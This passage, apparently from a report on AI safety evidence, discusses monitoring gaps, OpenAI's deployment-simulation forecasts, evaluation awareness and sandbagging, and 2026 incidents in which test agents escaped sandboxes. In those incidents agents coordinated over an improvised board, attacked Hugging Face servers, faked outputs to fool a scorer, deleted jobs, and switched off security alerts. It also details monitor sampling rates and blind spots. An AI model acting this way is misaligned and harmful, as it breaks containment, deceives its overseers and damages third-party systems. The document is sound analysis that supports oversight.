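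This makes widespread misuse unlikely, but a single careful person could have escaped notice. Staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they could not find anything it had missed. Anthropic could use the deliberate tests to estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed. If 500 of the tests had involved dangerous biology and Sonnet 5 had flagged 400, it would have missed about a fifth of such conversations, and perhaps a larger share of those where someone was trying to hide their purpose.

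Someone could also have spread a project over many harmless-looking conversations, and a search that judges each transcript separately could miss it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic defends keeping customers' data for 30 days by arguing that work on a biological weapon need not produce any single request that looks harmful.

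Misuse could also go unnoticed in the deliberate tests. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job testing its models at one of the outside companies. That person's questions would have looked like the other testers' questions, because testers were hired to ask dangerous questions. Staff could have read all 378 transcripts without learning what each tester intended or what anyone did with the answers.

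Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes that serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees that repeated exchanges are necessary, because someone who has solved every problem but one might need only a single good answer. Which position is right depends on how far along the person already is, and a transcript may not reveal that.

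Both think there may be other gaps like this one. Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would now suspect they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running. Testers would not find such a route by attacking a working classifier for thousands of hours. They would have to list every way of reaching the model and check each one.

### The agents nobody was monitoring

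Anthropic at least had transcripts from the contractor platforms to search, but it had no such record in another case from the August report, which rud.is and Mowshowitz both describe. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of these agents deleted many jobs running on the computers.

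Anthropic discovered the agents because people noticed the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that had copied a file instead might never have been noticed.

The old instructions had removed the permission checks, and because of the gap in monitoring, nobody was watching when that happened. Counting permission checks and monitoring as independent protections would make a safety argument too optimistic about a case like this, because the same agent lost both. Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers.

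Monitoring can be thin even where it exists. One of Anthropic's monitors reads both the prompts and the responses in a sample of internal traffic. It samples 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other traffic that involves tools. If an agent takes ten harmful actions and the monitor samples each one independently, the chance that it reads at least one is

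1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94% at the higher rate, and 1 − 0.998^10 ≈ 2% at the lower.

Another monitor, which reads only responses, improves these chances and passes anything it flags to the first monitor. A monitor can still read a harmful action without recognising the harm. Anthropic filters the alerts to reduce its reviewers' workload, and they read about 50 trajectories a week. Mowshowitz notes that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

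### GPT-6 Astra with and without its classifiers

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to publish results both with and without safeguards. Both can be valid because they describe different systems.

The refusals show what an ordinary customer gets, but not what a skilled attacker could get after weeks of trying. AISI's results are a better guide to what a person could do after bypassing the classifiers, or reaching the model by a route where they weren't running, as Anthropic's contractors did.

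Some products have reduced safeguards. Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program offers qualifying security professionals three levels of access and blocks fewer of their requests than it does for the general public. Testing with every classifier on would understate what these customers can do, and testing with every classifier off might overstate it, so each level needs its own test.

The results with and without classifiers can be combined if someone knows how often the classifiers are running. Let q be the share of dangerous requests that pass through working classifiers, r_on the share of those that still get a harmful answer, and r_off the share that get one when the classifiers are off. Overall, the share of dangerous requests that get a harmful answer is

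r = q × r_on + (1 − q) × r_off

Suppose r_on is 0.1%, r_off is 20%, and the classifiers are running for 99% of dangerous requests (q = 0.99). Then r is about 0.3%, and two-thirds of the harmful answers come from the 1% of requests that no classifier checked. Classifiers that never failed would remove only the other third. Tests of the model and its classifiers can measure r_on and r_off, but measuring q requires checking the routes people actually use. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, q was zero for eleven months.

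## Predicting behaviour by replaying past conversations, 2026

Developers can only write tests for problems somebody has thought of, which is how the flattering update to GPT-4o got through OpenAI's checks. An alternative is to have the new model respond to conversations people have had with the current one, then examine its answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method, which the company calls deployment simulation and uses alongside its other tests. The method can reveal problems nobody was looking for. It also produces an estimate of how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use, which OpenAI can check after release.

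### How a replay works

Suppose that people are using model Y and OpenAI is about to release model X. Williams and colleagues, whose study contains the full results, work in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep everything up to and including each message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as they can make it to the real product.
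3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. They add anything new to their list, fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. The grader is another AI model, which reads the final reply and labels it.
5. If OpenAI releases X, they run the same graders on people's real conversations with X and compare the rates.

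For example, if a user once asked GPT-5.2 for three recent court rulings, GPT-5.4 receives the same request after the same earlier messages, and the grader checks whether GPT-5.4 made up a ruling.

Let c stand for one category of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the share of replies that show c when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations, and r_c(X) for the share when people really use X. The forecast is that

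r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

The forecast error is the larger of the predicted and true rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The replay stops after the new model's first reply, because the user's next message answered the old model and may make no sense after the new reply. Simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. But a single reply can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long conversation.

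### The conversations in the study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of behaviour: 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and help with violent crime, and nine kinds of misaligned action, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

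The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations by OpenAI's own staff, as well as all data from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API through which other companies build products. The main results therefore cover individuals chatting with ChatGPT and do not directly measure how office assistants or coding agents behave. They may also miss the most sensitive requests, if people save those for Temporary Chats.

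### Forecasting which problems would grow

OpenAI already had another way to forecast misbehaviour in nine of the harmful-content categories. It keeps sets of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor did, OpenAI can expect more misbehaviour after release.

Nine categories over three launches give 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. When Williams and colleagues included the misaligned actions, for which they had no difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with large changes. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the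 researchers made the others after the models had been released.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so every score was zero, while the rate in real use rose, fell, then rose again. The simulation predicted the direction of each change correctly. However, the real rate never exceeded 4.6 per 100,000, so the replays contained very few cases and some of this success may be luck.

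Across all 20 categories and three launches, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are around a hundred times as common as others, and measuring the previous model would already show which ones.

### Compared with assuming no change

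The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Overall, the simulation did not beat this forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A test for an advantage gave p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about two-thirds of the time.

The score depends on how probable each forecast made the counts that later occurred. If K of N replies show the misbehaviour and the forecast rate is p, the loss is

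−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. Frequent misbehaviour affects this score more than rare misbehaviour, whatever the harm, so a few common categories largely decided the result.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
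| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would invent tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that the no-change forecast missed. But it also predicted that false statements of fact would fall by half, and they became more common. In the overall score, this error almost exactly cancelled the gain on tool results. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

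Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of 11 categories; elsewhere it was closer in three of nine. This is a fair account of the method's strength, but before release nobody knows which categories will change, and developers have only the forecast to go on. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories and got the direction right in five. In the other three (harassment, false facts and calculator hacking), it forecast a fall but the rate rose, which is more dangerous than the opposite error.

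The evidence that replaying conversations predicts better than the difficult prompts is also weaker for rates than for direction. OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results, but these forecasts came too late to inform the release decision. The March forecasts had no clear advantage over the difficult prompts (p = 0.13), while the April forecasts did (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count the April result as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

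### Searching for new failures

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success in finding new misalignment. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed it before the release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They acknowledge that finding one fairly common behaviour in hindsight is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

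For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three replies per 100,000, and the audit of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 replies, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit never overlooking a behaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample.

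OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay was unrealistic or because people's conversations changed. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations. Leaving out the letter c, the full error is

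r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first bracket compares a replay of GPT-5.4's deployment with the deployment itself. Both have the same model and kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the environment. The second bracket compares two replays in the same environment, so any difference comes from the prefixes. The two errors multiply, so they partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

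The environment caused the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment therefore contributed a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search in March does not return what it returned in January, and a behaviour that involves a browser probably depends on the details of how the browser responds.

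OpenAI finds this encouraging because it can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. That is reasonable, but users had little reason to behave differently between the two sets of conversations in the study. GPT-5.2's conversations ran to the end of January 2026, GPT-5.4's came from two weeks in March, and both models were chatbots in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

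### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's next step depends on what its last command returned, but developers can rarely recreate every file and website as it was during the original conversation. They also can't test an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it damages them, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI staff who had worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The model that imitated the tools could draw on:

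- the original trajectory, so that an identical command got an identical result, including any temporary fault;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a database of past commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A third model judged realism by trying to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair, one real and one simulated. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories, its misalignment rates were close to those in real use, though the difference was only just within the margin of error. In most categories, the replays of GPT-5.5 forecast more misalignment than GPT-5.4 had shown.

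This is a considerable technical success on the trajectories it covers, all of which came from staff whose code OpenAI could fully restore. The original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a different path, which may be where the most worrying behaviour occurs. In a replay of the long-running model's search for a way out of its sandbox, the imitated tools would have had to return made-up results for what it found.

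### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models respond to 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

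External auditors usually can't see a model's raw reasoning, and some misalignment is hard to recognise without it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned actions from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common in a chatbot, but couldn't reliably compare two similar models. WildChat may be unusually good at predicting the behaviour of OpenAI's models because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Nobody has validated a similar public collection for agents.

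### When the next deployment differs from the last

A replay assumes that people will ask the new model for roughly what they asked the old one. Take an invented assistant that misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies. The developer gives the next version access to users' email, and within a month 20% of its work involves sending messages, where it misbehaves 200 times per 100,000. The overall rate is

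0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 48 per 100,000

The replay would forecast about 10, because nobody asked the old assistant to send an email. A sample ten times larger would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

If the old conversations had included a few such requests, the developer could have replayed more of those and adjusted for their expected share. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of over-sampling to find rare failures, but they note that it won't work if old prefixes never bring out a danger that comes with a new ability. Wider access causes the same problem. The companies that used Claude Mythos Preview to look for software vulnerabilities were approved defenders, so their conversations would be a poor guide to what the public would try with it. Replays are therefore weakest just after a change in access or tools, when a developer most needs a new forecast. The developer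 could give the new tool to a small group first and replay their conversations before releasing it to everyone, so that the forecast draws on at least a small sample of new uses instead of a guess.

### Whether a model recognises a test

Schoen and Nitishinskaya observe in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, has already influenced the results of alignment tests. "Metagaming" is reasoning about the oversight itself, such as what a grader would like to see.

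Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave finished trajectories to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for metagaming.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for gaming the score | SWE-Bench, a coding test |
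|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

On all three measures, the replay resembled real use far more than the alignment tests did. Ordinary tests often contained crude giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In real use, the false alarms came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

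The comparison was easy for the replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing prefixes from its own conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can also reveal a test, even one that replays a real conversation. OpenAI also says that each generation of models gets better at detecting tests, so a newer model may recognise a test environment that an older one did not.

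### What the model thinks the test is for

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being watched.

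The gap depended on what the models thought the test was for, not just on whether they knew they were being tested. When the researchers told the models only that they were in an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in the material an agent reads). Presumably they mistook the warning for one of these instructions and ignored it.

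That difference could exist because confusing cases are harder both to interpret and to handle. But Hsu and Arnesen also gave models true or false explanations of the test's purpose, and the success rate moved substantially in opposite directions. A model's interpretation of the test's purpose can therefore change what it does.

A test score is difficult to correct because the gap between test and real use varies. The overall success rate in the test was 46%. Adding the smallest gap gives 56% in real use, and adding the largest gives 83%. In a test for lying, a model that guessed the test's purpose might well behave better than usual, so the correction would have to go the other way. The situations from the test and from real use were only roughly comparable, and six models from one company are a small sample. OpenAI has begun to track the gap as a separate measurement, which could serve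 as an assumption indicator for its other tests.

### Scenarios built from real transcripts

Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that the company said in a 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to attract less monitoring. A low score might therefore not mean that the model lacks those abilities.

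To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts of its staff's real work and runs them on realistic computer systems. OpenAI's replays use a random sample of unaltered conversations, whereas evaluators who build scenarios can choose a transcript and add a temptation. For instance, they could take a session in which an employee asked an agent to tidy up old files and put a locked folder in the agent's way. This tests how the agent behaves in a dangerous situation that may be too rare to appear in a random sample. It can't show how often such situations occur, and the agent may recognise the test because of the added folder.

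Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it cannot be sure how much the extra realism helps. According to Kumari, it intends to keep other arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. This is prudent, but the same Risk Report warns that models may understand the monitoring better than researchers think. If they do, monitoring may share a weakness with realistic tests.

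### Fixed tests, observation and adversarial audits

In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI described how it combines three kinds of evidence about alignment. Fixed tests cover risks the company already knows about. It can give each new model the same tasks to check whether a problem has returned or a correction has worked. These tests miss anything outside the chosen situations, and a model that works out how the grader scores it can distort the result.

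The second kind of evidence comes from watching models during training and in use, including inside the company, and from deployment simulation. The situations are real or nearly real, so problems can appear that nobody had written a test for. In one internal case that Infobae describes, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. Observation can show how often such failures happen under present conditions, if the monitors recognise them. It can't cover conditions that don't exist yet, and in live use it finds a failure only after the model has had the chance to do damage.

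For the third kind, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour in another model. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. As the news site РБК-Украина notes, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how common a problem is in real use. An audit may find nothing because it was too weak.

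An auditor might need 10,000 attempts to make a model use somebody else's password once. The behaviour could be rarer in real work, because nobody is trying to provoke it, or more common, because the auditor never thought of the everyday task that leads to it. After finding the behaviour, OpenAI could write a grader for it and count how often it occurs in replayed conversations, which would give a rate for ordinary chats. To get a rate for coding agents, OpenAI would need to run replays with convincing tools or monitor the agents at work.

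## Test environments assumed to be isolated, July to November 2026

Testers have to let a model attempt dangerous tasks to find out the most dangerous things it can do. When OpenAI measures hacking ability, it switches off the classifiers that would block hacking and gives the model tools, a target and plenty of time. During such a test, a capable model runs with fewer safeguards than the models ordinary customers use. The test is therefore itself a deployment, and it is acceptable only if the environment is sealed so that nothing the model does can affect anyone outside.

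Company safety rules that focus on release may not cover risks that arise during testing. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, but required them during development only for models that reached the next level, "Critical".

A sealed environment has to keep agents apart as well as keep them in. Suppose that 100 agents try to get out of a test, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If they can't communicate, an average of 0.1 agents will escape. The chance that at least one succeeds is

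1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%.

Suppose 100 agents each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of a sandbox. On average, 0.1 agents escape. If the first to escape can tell the other 99 how it got out, and they all follow, the average rises to 9.5, nearly a hundred times as many, even though the sandbox is as strong as before. These numbers are invented, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found a way out and a way to communicate.

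### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The test that led to the attack was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a package store inside OpenAI's network, and the store had its own connection to fetch new packages.

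The test therefore depended on agents being unable to escape through the store. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox, but agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the store. They reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a group of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

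OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They found that the research model accounted for most of the activity, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%. Some agents read the board, recognised an attack on somebody else's systems, and refused to take part.

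Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to an ExploitGym run. Staff connected the run to Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

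### Warning signs from May onwards

OpenAI's agents had already gained forbidden internet access in the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run could not open the online files its task required, and it tried to reach the internet through the package store. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. Staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the store, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several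 warning signs and failed to act on them.

The leaders responsible for the early July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents could lead to. If they had, they might have asked whether the sandbox could contain these agents, instead of asking which weakness to close. Boeing made a comparable mistake when it repeated its hazard assessment of the 737 MAX but kept its old assumption about the pilots.

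The spring escapes may also have changed the research model. OpenAI had trained it while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. Training sometimes rewarded agents for solving a task by going outside its limits, and OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during one training run. Poor isolation in training therefore probably made the model more likely to break out of a test.

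### What the agents were trying to do

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Within four hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They continued because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They had read about this check in the published description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version did not include it. METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

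OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Keeping answers off the internet helps prevent agents from stealing them, but it would not have stopped agents that already had the flags and were worried about the scorer. Removing impossible tasks would help in both cases. So would rewarding agents for reporting such tasks and stopping, which OpenAI says it now does more often in training.

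METR's conclusion about motive is based on the reasoning that agents wrote in about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, one of these models did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. About 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small trials, and the agents seemed to be preparing to deceive the scorer, and only rarely people.

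OpenAI chose the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove confidential information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the researchers but criticised the narrow scope, which left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own machines. One wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

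The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. OpenAI has since published a framework for disclosing misalignment, with six initial reports, according to its *Safety Systems* page. The page also lists findings on unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites.

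### Other tests that relied on different assumptions

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. OpenAI's sandbox had weaknesses that even its makers did not know about. Misconfiguration is a simpler failure than an unknown weakness because the environment never matched what the testers believed, and people can discover the mismatch without waiting for a model to expose it.

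eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model accessed real organisations during an evaluation. The incidents at Meta and Google arose in tests run by Irregular, a security contractor. When a contractor runs a test, the developer knows more about the model and the contractor knows more about the network. Each may assume that the other has checked whether this network can hold this model.

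AISI, the British institute, intended the agents in its July runs to have internet access, so it did not assume they were isolated. Testers who give an agent internet access rely on it to keep to its task when it can reach other people's systems, or on someone to stop it in time. Better network filtering would solve this problem only if it limited the agent to approved destinations. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

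| Test | Assumption to check | A check before the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Even a very capable agent cannot get out through a shared service | Have equally capable models attack the environment |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Staff have configured the environment as intended | Try to reach an outside website from inside it |
| Irregular's tests for Meta and Google | The contractor's environment is as secure as the developer believes | Inspect it together, with the model's abilities in mind |
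| AISI's July runs | An agent with internet access keeps to its task | Put decoy systems within the agent's reach |

### Watching a test without blocking it

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on the July evaluations. A classifier that blocked hacking would have ruined the measurement, but a monitor that only reads and raises alerts would have let OpenAI measure the model's full ability while still overseeing the tests.

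The company could also have learned how the same model behaved with ordinary safeguards. In experiments after the incident, it found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also indicates that the test, without those safeguards, had depended much more on its sandbox.

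In August OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. While it strengthened its research systems, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

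OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for responding to the most serious alerts. It expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within that time that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

The delay before an alert depends partly on how often the monitor checks an agent's work. In the most advanced training runs, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An agent may therefore do a lot between checks if its turn is long. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

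### The incident of 20 September

In September an agent in an OpenAI training run had to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. OpenAI meant it to use only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the filtering of one network service and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model had no route to the live internet and that the monitors would notice if it found one.

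The assumption about internet access was wrong, but the monitoring worked as assumed. The monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If staff had followed the 30-minute rule, they would have paused it about two hours earlier.

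OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. The model's reward signal had already penalised this behaviour, which may have made such attempts rarer but did not prevent this one.

In May, July and September, agents looked for a way out when they could not do a task as intended because the files were online, the task was apparently impossible, or the search tool did not help. OpenAI's review of its training runs also found more probing when tools did not work as expected. The share of tasks with broken tools or no known solution would therefore make a good assumption indicator. OpenAI could measure this share before an agent found a gap, and it would be easier to reduce than the number of undiscovered weaknesses in a network.

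### Evidence from a replay and from a new incident

On 29 October OpenAI published the result of running its expanded monitoring system on recorded activity from the July incident. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

Like the replay of the long-running model's failures, this was a favourable test, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of the same kinds of behaviour. OpenAI could make the test harder by improving a monitor using only the activity from May and June, then replaying the activity from July.

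The replay also could not show how the agents would have acted if they had known about the monitors. The July agents worked without these monitors, but they tried to alter records that they thought the scorer would read. They might have written their reasoning differently if they had expected a monitor to read it. Nor could the replay test how people would respond to an alert. The alert in June had reached people who then let the run continue. The news site Diario TI adds that OpenAI carried out the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

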